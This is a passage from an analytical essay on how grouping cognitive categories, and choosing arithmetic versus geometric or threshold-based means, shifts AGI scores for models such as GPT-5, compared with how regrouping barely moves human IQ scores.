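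They also tried other assignments. Adding vision and hearing to either group changed the ratio by less than 0.03. Moving long-term memory to the fluid group made much more difference. It raises GPT-5's plain mean from 56.3% to 66.3%. The two memory categories lower the crystallized group's score from 96.7% to 66.0%, but they lower the fluid group's score only from 46.7% to 36.0%, because that group is already weak.

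This choice affects the model because the strength of AI's influence on human abilities rises steeply with the ratio. Under the original assignment, the only one used in the simulations, the ratio is 0.54 and the influence starts at 8% of its maximum. With the other assignment, the ratio would be 0.66 and the influence would start at 16%.

Another small set of categories shows how easily regrouping can change which abilities are counted. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* counts four cognitive areas for half of its generality measure, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same scheme to compare programs that model analogies and metaphors. In the corresponding categories, GPT-5 scores 100% for mathematics, 70% for reasoning, 40% for vision and 95% for language (the average of knowledge and literacy), which gives a mean of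 76%. Most of the increase over 57% comes from leaving out memory, speed and hearing, so it is little evidence of how merging categories affects the score.

### Forecasts based on the score

In an article, Khoja and Hiscott used the October 2025 score to predict when AGI will arrive. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gave a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

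They looked at the categories where GPT-5 lost many points and asked what kind of advance each would need, rather than extrapolating from the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The advance could be ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a shift as large as the one to pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They expected ordinary work to be enough for vision, hearing, speed, reasoning, working memory and hallucinations. Models were already improving at several of these. For example, GPT-4o scored 38.8% on a test of spatial navigation memory, and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, and they considered it the most uncertain gap.

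This method depends less on the grouping than a trend line would, because the reasons for expecting progress in hearing don't change if hearing is merged with vision. But the forecast still needs a threshold, and the grouping can affect whether a system passes 95%.

Suppose ordinary engineering closes every gap except memory storage, which needs a breakthrough that never comes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about such a system, which would be perfect except for a kind of amnesia. The table below shows what it would score if storage were grouped in different ways, and how good its storage would have to be for it to reach 95%. The last column shows how much GPT-5's total would rise if it got full marks for storage and nothing else changed.

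| Treatment of memory storage | Total with zero storage | Storage mark needed for 95% | GPT-5's gain from full storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged with retrieval and working memory | 95.8% | 0% | 4.2 points |
| Merged with retrieval | 94.4% | 10% | 5.6 points |
| Its own category (published) | 90% | 50% | 10 points |
| Split into its three sub-abilities | 75% | 80% | 25 points |

A system that can't learn anything new would pass Khoja's threshold if memory were a single category, but would fall 20 points short if storage were split into associative, meaningful and verbatim memory. The published grouping lies between these and requires real progress on storage, though a system that is perfect at everything else needs only half marks there. Anyone who thinks AGI must be able to learn from experience would do better to require a minimum storage score than to rely on a total of 95%.

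Grouping doesn't affect whether a system scores 100%, but it does change when a trend line reaches 100%. A straight line through the published scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100% in early 2029. The line reaches 100% in mid-2028 if storage and retrieval are merged, and in early 2030 if knowledge, literacy and mathematics are merged. At most one of these dates can be right, because a system that scores 100% on one list scores 100% on all three. A line through two points is a poor forecast under any grouping.

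### The claims of September 2026

As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the stronger models released since. In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI was here.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). That weekend, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in a social media post that "AGI has arrived" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'*, Washington Examiner). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar claim he made in March and the lack of agreement about what it meant.

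The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. The society, which also runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks. Its evidence included

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics
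- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools
- 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the lower of the two ARC-AGI-3 figures, from a standard setup in which a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher figure comes from a setup that also preserves OpenAI's own reasoning state between requests. The AGI Society adds that ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating even a perfect result as proof of AGI.

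These results are impressive, but few of them would raise an AGI score much, because the benchmarks in the comparison were designed for other purposes. The mathematics score has a ceiling, which GPT-5 had already reached, so Astra's result on FrontierMath adds nothing. ARC-AGI-3 mostly concerns reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing three points out of ten. If Astra earned all three and matched GPT-5 everywhere else, it would score 60%. That isn't an estimate of its real score, which also depends on vision, hearing, hallucinations and memory, where Astra may well be better too.

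Memory storage is again difficult to compare across groupings. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agrees that AGI is here, under its own definition of software that can learn new skills, collaborate and build tools. It credits Astra with learning during the ARC-AGI-3 test but adds that "the learning dies with the run". Forrester therefore considers self-learning, one of its three criteria, just barely met. The October 2025 score from Hendrycks and colleagues tests storage in a new session, so the same learning would earn zero for memory storage, one of their ten categories.

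Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the October 2025 paper, rejected Huang's claim by pointing to a list of ten difficult tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, rather than to the AGI score. According to the AGI Society, they proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Whether a system reaches eight also depends on what counts as one task. A system that failed three would fall short, but if two of those three were counted as one task, it would have failed only two.

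## Why does regrouping barely change a person's IQ but change an AI's score?

The regroupings that give GPT-5 AGI scores from 47% to 65% would change most people's IQs by only a point or two. An IQ test also adds up results on different abilities, but people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others. An IQ also only shows how someone compares with other people, while an AGI score measures the distance to a fixed standard.

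### Reweighting correlated tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's results on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's results. If it accounts for 40% of the variation in every test, and the tests have nothing else in common, any two tests correlate at 0.4.

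Correlations like these make it hard to change people's order by changing the weights. Suppose that n tests all have a correlation of r with each other, and that the results are standardised, so that every test has an average of zero and the same spread. Two evaluators use different weights, w₁ to wₙ and v₁ to vₙ, and each set adds up to 1. The correlation between their totals is

correlation = (r + (1 − r)Σwv) / √[(r + (1 − r)Σw²) × (r + (1 − r)Σv²)]

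Here Σwv is the sum of w₁v₁, w₂v₂ and so on. If there are many tests and none has a large share of the weight, all three sums are close to zero, and the correlation is close to r/r, which is 1. What the tests have in common gets full weight in both totals, while what is specific to each test mostly averages out. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, proved a more general theorem of this kind that doesn't assume all the correlations are equal.

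The next table shows the formula's results for three regroupings of ten equally weighted categories. The IQ column assumes a correlation of 0.4 and rescales each total to the usual IQ scale (average 100, standard deviation 15). About two-thirds of people would move by less than the figure shown.

| Regrouping | Correlation with the original total if r = 0 | Correlation if r = 0.4 | Typical change in IQ | Change in GPT-5's AGI score |
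|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge memory storage with retrieval | 0.976 | 0.997 | 1.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Merge knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 0.934 | 0.991 | 2.1 points | −9.9 points |
| Merge everything except memory storage | 0.600 | 0.901 | 6.7 points | −25.3 points |

A small merger would hardly change how people rank even if the abilities were unrelated, because the old and new weights are so similar. The positive manifold matters most for drastic regroupings. The last regrouping gives half the weight to a single ability, and people would still rank in much the same order.

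Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, examined how much weights matter when, for example, a university predicts students' grades from several test results. He compared the best possible weights with equal ones. For k unrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, he calculated that using equal weights would reduce the share of variation explained by an expected k/96 at most. He left out a factor of two in the proof's integral, so the figure should be k/48. With three predictors, that is about 6% of the variation, which is still modest.

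In practice, equal weights can even do better than weights estimated from a single sample. The estimated weights partly fit chance patterns in that sample, which won't recur in the next one.

### Replacing the tests altogether

Spearman thought the choice of tests hardly matters for measuring *g*, provided there are enough of them and each depends on *g* to some extent. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". Regrouping keeps the same tests, so a much weaker assumption is enough to make it harmless.

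Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested the stronger claim in 2004, using three sets of tests, or batteries, taken by the same participants in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The study also included many of the twins' spouses and relatives. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010), which used data from 433 of the participants, describes the batteries, which had 14, 17 and 11 tests ranging from vocabulary and arithmetic to mentally folding paper and remembering pictures. Johnson's team extracted a general factor from each battery and found that the three factors were "completely correlated".

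Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the study with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. These had many tests of perception and dexterity and few that relied on words. The correlations between general factors were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test. That test consists of four very similar matrix puzzles, and its lowest correlation with another battery's factor was 0.77. So the choice of tests does matter if a battery has only a few and they are all alike.

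These are correlations between factors, and factor analysis removes much of the random error that affects actual scores. Major's results give an idea of what happens with only a few tests. He drew small batteries at random from the Minnesota data and estimated how closely the general factor from each would track a person's true *g*. The average correlation was 0.92 for batteries of eight tests, 0.88 for four and 0.79 for two.

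Published IQ tests are longer and more balanced than that. Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela (2013) examined three popular ones in *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* and found that *g* explained 82 to 83% of the variation in overall scores. Together, *g* and the narrower factors explained 89 to 91%. Regrouping mainly changes how much those narrower factors count, so it can't change the overall score much.

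### How an IQ test split one of its categories

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children provides a real example. Its fourth edition had four categories, one of which was perceptual reasoning. The fifth edition, published in 2014, split this into visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning. The full-scale IQ comes from ten subtests in the fourth edition and seven in the fifth, and each subtest counts equally. The weights are therefore:

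| Category | Fourth edition | Fifth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Perceptual reasoning: visual-spatial part | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Perceptual reasoning: fluid part | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Working memory | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Processing speed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

When the old perceptual reasoning category was split in two, its share of the full-scale IQ rose from 30% to 43%. The increase came from the publisher's choice of which subtests to count, because the full-scale IQ adds up subtests, not categories. If the test had averaged its categories, the split itself would have raised the share from 25% to 40%.

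Either way, that's a large change in weight, but it should have had little effect on children's scores. If the five areas in the table correlate at 0.4 with each other, totals with the old and new weights correlate at 0.99, and two-thirds of children would move by less than about two points.

The actual agreement between editions is lower. Researchers who normed the fifth edition on 660 children outside the United States found corrected correlations with the fourth edition of 0.67 to 0.91 across full-scale IQ and category scores. The two editions use partly different subtests, and children don't perform identically on two occasions, so most of the disagreement probably isn't due to the weights.

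The profile in a sample *WISC-V Score Report* shows why regrouping barely changes one child's result. The child scored 106 for verbal comprehension, 111 for visual-spatial ability, 94 for fluid reasoning, 82 for working memory and 95 for processing speed. The plain average of the five is 97.6. Merging visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning back into one category would lower it to 96.4. The official IQ is 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 91 to 103, so the 1.2-point change is much smaller than ordinary measurement error.

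This child's category scores differ by up to 29 points, which is enough to interest a psychologist. But if the correlations between categories are 0.4, about two-thirds of a person's scores in ten categories will lie within 11 points of their average. Splitting one category in two would therefore typically move the average by only about one IQ point.

Some people have very uneven profiles. Someone with severe amnesia, for example, might score 100 in nine categories and 40 in memory. The plain average is 94, and splitting memory into two categories, each scored 40, lowers it to 89. The positive manifold makes such profiles rare, but regrouping can still change the score of a person who has one.

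### A rank and a distance

Regrouping could matter even in a population with moderate profiles if scores measured something other than rank. For example, a pupil who gets 90% in mathematics, 70% in English, and 40% in both history and geography has an average of 60%, and fails if the school's pass mark is 65%. If the school merges history and geography into one subject, the average rises to 67% and the pupil passes. But if most classmates also find those two subjects hard, their averages will rise by about as much, and the pupil's rank will stay roughly the same.

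Wainer's method for producing a good total is to make sure that a higher result means the same thing on every variable, standardise the variables, and add them up. Standardising removes the difference between hard and easy tests, because the average result on each becomes zero. Similarly, the publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample, then converts the results so that the average person of each age scores 100. If a new grouping gave more weight to a subject that everyone finds hard, the raw totals would fall, but the conversion would bring the average back to 100.

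The AGI score has no such step, because Hendrycks and colleagues fixed its 100% without reference to other AI systems. The effect of changing the weights from w to v has two parts:

change in total = Σ(v − w) × (average result) + Σ(v − w) × (this system's result − average result)

The averages here are each category's average across the whole population of systems. The first part is the same for every system, so it doesn't affect correlations or rankings. Converting to IQ removes it, but an AGI score includes all of it. It can be large for today's AI models because, as a group, they are much better at some categories than at others.

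### Do correlations between AI models help?

There is good evidence that AI models have a positive manifold too, at least on tests that use text, so one might expect their scores to be as stable as people's. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between those benchmarks as 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. All three figures are higher than is usual for people.

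*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors where other studies found one, and each explained a substantial share of the variation. The average correlation in its smaller sample of 29 models was 0.56, which would still keep rankings fairly stable.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to see how the pattern changed over time. The average correlation between the eight benchmarks with enough data was 0.82, partly because early models were bad at everything and later ones were better at everything. On four of these benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 among models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, though he had only four models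 for the last period, which he says is too few to confirm it. Another possible reason is that the newest models all scored close to full marks on some tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

A correlation of 0.43 is about what psychologists find in people, so regrouping should usually not change the order of AI models. It can still reorder closely matched models, which are the ones people most want to rank.

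The order can be completely stable while the totals move a long way, as these three imaginary models show:

| | Knowledge | Memory | Total | Total with memory split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 0 | **40** | 26.7 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 10 | **50** | 36.7 |
| Model 3 | 100 | 20 | **60** | 46.7 |

Knowledge and memory have a correlation of 1 here, which is stronger than in any real population. Splitting memory takes 13.3 points off every model's total, so the order of the models and the gaps between them stay the same. The split would therefore change nothing if we converted the totals to an IQ scale, but it moves every model's AGI score further from 100%. The totals drop because each model scores 80 points lower on memory than on knowledge, and a correlation doesn't measure that difference.

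The studies of AI models also provide little evidence about the categories where GPT-5 is weakest. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" partly because their benchmarks didn't test spatial ability. Memory storage would be hard to include in such an analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, and if every model in a sample gets the same score on a test, that test's correlation with other tests is undefined. Krakauer makes this point about benchmarks on which all the best models score near the maximum, and it applies equally to a test that they all fail. A factor analysis would have to drop such a test, but the AGI score would still give it full weight.

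An evaluator could make an AGI score as stable as an IQ by measuring each model against other models. Krakauer does this with five benchmarks. He rescales his general factor so that the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, gets 100. GPT-4 gets 58 on this scale, compared with 27% on the October 2025 AGI score. But a score of 100 only means that no other model in the sample did better. If he added a stronger model and rescaled, o1-preview would fall below 100 even if its abilities hadn't changed.

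## Do other ways of combining the categories remove the problem?

Every total so far has been a plain average, in which ten extra points for mathematics make up for ten missing from memory. Several researchers prefer averages that give weak categories more influence, so that it is harder for a system to score well while completely lacking an important ability. But these averages can also make the total more sensitive to grouping, because merging a very weak category with a stronger one hides the weakness these averages are meant to expose.

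### Averages that penalise weakness

Suppose a system scores 90% in one category and 10% in another. There are several ways to combine the two:

- The plain, or arithmetic, mean is 50%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%.
- The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of the reciprocals. Here that is 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or 18%.
- The minimum is 10%.

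All four would give 50% to a system that scored 50% in both categories. They belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Lowering p reduces how much a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another.

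*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, uses the geometric mean to combine three aspects of quality. Its example compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have a plain average of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335, so the geometric mean shows the serious weakness in the second set.

It disappears again if we merge the last two aspects. The second set then becomes 1 and 0.4, and its geometric mean rises to 0.632, above the first set's, which stays at 0.6.

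### A stricter AGI score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the October 2025 score because outstanding results in some abilities can hide a complete failure in others. Abilities also depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting storage, so a severe weakness in one ability should hold back the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, though their score is a plain average.

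Fourati computes the power mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He uses a range because the extremes have drawbacks. The plain mean can hide a disaster, the harmonic mean can collapse when a profile is uneven, and the minimum doesn't change at all unless the worst category improves. A true zero would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal zero, so he replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. His published results, in per cent, are:

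| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **7** |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | **24** |

These use the first version of the October 2025 marks. With the corrected marks, GPT-5's average over p is 23%.

Some of Fourati's support for these numbers is weak. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which two settings of the model scored about 18% and 10%. He also compares GPT-4's 7% with its 6% on a different reasoning test. But there is no reason why the share of hard puzzles a model solves should equal its average over hearing, memory and mathematics. He also says that a person's overall intelligence score reflects adequate ability in every area. IQ scores don't guarantee this, because strengths can offset weaknesses in them too.

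His main argument doesn't depend on this. A system that can't retain anything new lacks something that general intelligence requires, however good its mathematics is. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers put entire codebases into a model's context to use a kind of working memory in place of storage. This compensates to some extent, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A mean that allows some compensation, but less than the plain average does, is a reasonable way to represent this.

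### Regrouping GPT-5 under the strict means

The following table contains original calculations that apply the same formulas to the corrected marks under several groupings. As before, a merged category's score is the plain mean of its parts.

| Grouping | Categories | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's average | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 | 57.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 | **23.3** | 0 |
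| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 61.1 | 53.6 | 46.1 | **53.6** | 20 |
| Storage, retrieval and working memory merged | 8 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 50.7 | **57.6** | 26.7 |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 8 | 47.1 | 9.7 | 0.0 | **18.4** | 0 |
| Speed split into task speed and reaction speed | 11 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | **19.4** | 0 |
| Storage split into its three sub-abilities | 12 | 47.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | **15.2** | 0 |

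Merging storage with retrieval raises the plain mean by four points, but it raises Fourati's average by thirty because it replaces GPT-5's only zero with a merged score of 20%, which is still low but reduces that average much less. Splitting speed has the opposite effect because it gives GPT-5 a second zero, for reaction speed.

Under the geometric mean, it doesn't matter which category storage merges with. Averaging GPT-5's zero for storage with any score x gives x/2, so the merger always halves the product of the other nine scores. Of the 45 possible mergers of two categories, the nine that involve storage all give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 53.6%. The other 36 give between 12.5% and 14.0%, because they leave the zero in place and it has more weight among nine categories than among ten.

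Merging storage with retrieval raises GPT-4's score on Fourati's measure only from 7% to 8%, because GPT-4 still has zeros in reasoning, vision and hearing. GPT-5's lead therefore grows from 16 points to 46, although neither model's test results have changed.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same, to show that a modest improvement in the worst ability can raise the total substantially. With the corrected marks, this successor would score 54% on his measure. GPT-5 itself also scores 54% once storage and retrieval are merged. Merging the two categories therefore raises GPT-5's score as much as the improvement in storage would, even though the measure was designed to reward progress on bottlenecks.

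A defender of the geometric mean could argue that it should also be used to combine the parts of a merged category. If we merge storage and retrieval this way, their combined score is only 0.06%. GPT-5's overall geometric mean then rises to 28% instead of 54%, which is still nearly double the original 15%.

The problem also occurs without a zero or a floor. Fourati also applies his measure to 17 benchmarks from a Google report on Gemini 3 Pro, including two mathematics contests on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% and 1%. Merging the two contests would raise GPT-5.1's plain mean only from 58.2% to 58.9%, but its geometric mean from 39.7% to 47.9%.

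Regrouping can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher geometric mean than GPT-5.1 on the 17 benchmarks (42.3% to 39.7%), mainly because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on understanding computer screens. Merging that benchmark with one on reading charts would put GPT-5.1 ahead, 44.4% to 42.0%.

### How bad is a zero?

Under the published grouping, Fourati's floor largely determines how much GPT-5 loses for having no memory storage. With a floor of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean is 15.3%. A floor of 1% would give 38.6%, and a floor of one billionth would give 7.7%. With storage and retrieval merged, the score is 53.6% in all three cases because no category scores zero.

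Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but no test in the October 2025 score can distinguish one part in a million from zero. The floor's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. The main text of his paper describes scores from 0 to 100, but the published results fit a floor applied to scores from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, the same floor would be a hundred times smaller relative to full marks and would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of 10% instead of 16%.

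Many of the zeros also don't mean that an ability is missing. An AI can score zero on a speed test by falling only slightly short of the human standard. This loses only a few points in a plain average, but a geometric mean treats a slightly slow reaction as if the system could hardly react at all.

This matters most in Fourati's appendix, where he combines the sub-abilities within each category geometrically, using the paper's points as weights. GPT-5's score falls from 60% to 1.4% for hearing, from 40% to 1.1% for vision, from 30% to 0.01% for speed and from 70% to 19% for reasoning. GPT-4's score for reading and writing falls from 60% to 16%, mostly because it scores zero on letters and words, a sub-ability worth only one of the category's ten points.

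He concludes that the published category scores are inflated, and that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. Another interpretation is that the strict rule gives very different results depending on the level at which we apply it. If we apply the geometric mean directly to all 47 sub-abilities, weighted by their points, GPT-5 scores 1.3%, compared with 15.3% when we apply it to the ten categories. We could apply it at an even finer level, because the sub-abilities summarise several tasks. An evaluator has to choose a level below which to average scores instead, and the formula doesn't determine that level.

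Fourati's measure works with any set of tests and doesn't depend on a particular classification of abilities, which he presents as an advantage. Anyone can compute it for any list, but the result depends on the list more than a plain average does, at least for a system with a serious weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* includes both the weights and the rule for combining categories among the choices that psychological theory leaves open. With a strict rule, these two choices are hard to separate, because how much one bad category lowers the score depends on how many others there are.

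Still, this is no reason to return to the plain average. If memory storage really is a separate and essential faculty, then GPT-5 lacks an essential faculty and isn't a general system, and a total of 23% reflects that better than a total of 57%. Fourati's measure is useful for detecting such gaps once someone has decided which faculties are essential. It doesn't provide a way to decide that, and its exact percentage means little.

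### Requiring a pass in every category

Another approach requires a minimum score in each category instead of averaging the scores. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) combines minimum scores with a weighted geometric mean. He rates AI agents on ten axes, such as planning, memory and self-improvement, and a zero on any axis makes the total zero. To reach the level he calls full AGI, an agent must also pass thresholds that include 0.90 for planning and 0.85 for memory, but physical embodiment is optional.

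If a system must reach the same pass mark in every category, and a merged category's score is the average of its parts, merging can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. Splitting has the opposite effect. With a pass mark of 60%, the system that scores zero on memory storage and 100% on everything else fails if storage is its own category. It also fails if storage is merged with retrieval, because the merged score is 50%. Adding working memory to that category raises the score to 67%, and the system passes.

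So people have a reason to prefer broad categories if they want a system to pass, and narrow ones if they want it to fail. Chojecki sets one limit on splitting: each family of agents' tasks must contain at least five, so that a single unlucky result can't determine the family's result. This rules out very small families but still allows a wide range of groupings.

A threshold is more robust if it applies to a specific failure instead of a category. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a law firm deciding whether to use an AI research assistant. The firm rejects any final memo with an untraceable citation, however good the rest of it is. Merging citations and drafting into one category would not change this rule, because the rule applies to the failure itself. A rule for AGI could similarly require a system to remember new information after 48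 hours, whatever category the test belongs to.

Reynolds argues that whether strengths may offset failures depends on what the score is for. A weighted sum can be acceptable as a description, but not when a single failure is disqualifying, so one number can't serve both purposes well.

### Reporting a profile

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a way of measuring progress towards AGI that reports a profile instead of a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the eight.

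The evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first test the AI on a wide range of tasks that it hasn't seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the AI outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

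Human baselines solve a problem with the October 2025 scoring, in which the same percentage can represent very different levels of difficulty. With no total, there are also no weights between faculties. But the profile still depends on the grouping, which differs a good deal from that of Hendrycks and colleagues even though both lists have ten entries:

| Ability | October 2025 score | Google DeepMind's framework |
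|---|---|---|
| Vision and hearing | Two categories | Both in perception, which also covers text |
| World knowledge | Its own category | Part of memory |
| Working memory | Its own category | Part of executive functions |
| Mathematics | Its own category | Divided between reasoning and problem solving |
| Theory of mind | Part of reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Speed | Its own category | No faculty; a separate measure for all tasks |

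Each faculty also needs its own score, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to calculate it. They suggest that evaluators could simply combine the task results or use a statistical model to estimate ability from them. Either way, a single figure summarises many tasks, so strong results on some can hide weak results on others.

In this framework, for example, memory includes both knowledge of facts and memory for particular events. An AI might be three standard deviations above the human average on facts and two below it on events, which would put it at about the 99.9th and 2nd percentiles. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.4 in people and evaluators average them, the AI outperforms about 72% of people on memory. Its profile then shows memory as a strength, although it remembers events worse than almost everyone. The score for the separate learning faculty might reveal part of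 the problem, but that faculty also covers several kinds of learning, and a system could do well on some of them within a single session.

Being above the median on every faculty also becomes harder, for people as well as for machines, as the number of faculties grows. If people's scores on the faculties have correlations of 0.4 with each other, about 13% of people would be above the median on all of them with five faculties, 6% with ten, and 2.5% with twenty.

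In practice, the level of detail will also depend on which tests exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced Google DeepMind's framework, invited outside researchers to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. If they write twenty tests of planning and two of inhibition, a simple average of the executive function tests will mostly measure planning.

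A more detailed profile would reveal more, but it can still hide important changes. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and measured how scores changed. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, while the median size of the change on individual questions was almost seven points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. He therefore asks developers to keep results for individual questions and make them available in some form, at least to auditors, so that others can check the distinctions that matter for their purposes.

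## How do psychologists decide how many broad abilities there are?

Hendrycks and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team each chose ten categories, but their lists differ. Psychologists' lists of broad abilities have ranged from two to 17 entries. Correlations between tests have convinced most psychologists that abilities form some kind of hierarchy, but they disagree about how many broad abilities belong at its middle level. Statistics alone can't settle the number, because it depends on which tests people took, how many people took them and what the researcher wants to use the categories for.

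### From two abilities to seventeen

Raymond Cattell started with two abilities, fluid and crystallized, in the 1940s. His student John Horn later added others, including visual processing, short-term memory and speed. John Carroll instead reanalysed more than 460 existing datasets and published a list of eight broad abilities in 1993.

Horn and Carroll never agreed about *g*, but *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes their lists as essentially the same eight to ten abilities. Horn compared Carroll's survey to Mendeleev's periodic table. It's hard to believe the lists are arbitrary when two people with opposing theories arrived at such similar ones.

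Much of the growth since then has come from abilities that intelligence tests rarely measure. The 16 on McGrew's 2009 list include smell, touch and movement. *The Precipitous Decline* counts 17 in the latest version and notes that three of them, including touch, are unconfirmed. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* also counts 17 but concentrates on nine. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* counts about ten and reports that test batteries commonly measure seven. These totals don't really contradict each other, because someone who counts every proposed ability will get about twice as many as someone who counts only those that ordinary batteries measure.

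There was never one official list of broad abilities, although the name "CHC theory" suggests there was. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, describes their union as an arranged marriage. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded them to accept a joint name, mainly so that teams developing two tests for the same publisher could communicate more easily. Both men were soon unhappy with the name because people thought it meant they had agreed on a theory.

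Cattell's later scheme put the broad abilities on more than one level. He distinguished general capacities, such as fluid reasoning and memory, from more local sensory and motor powers, and he separated both from skills that people acquire from their environment, such as literacy and numeracy. In the October 2025 AGI score, literacy and reasoning are categories of the same kind and have the same weight.

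### Is long-term memory one ability or two?

The AGI score's two long-term memory categories follow a 2018 revision of CHC by Joel Schneider and McGrew. The revision split "long-term storage and retrieval" into learning efficiency (how well someone stores new information) and retrieval fluency (how quickly they can recall what they know).

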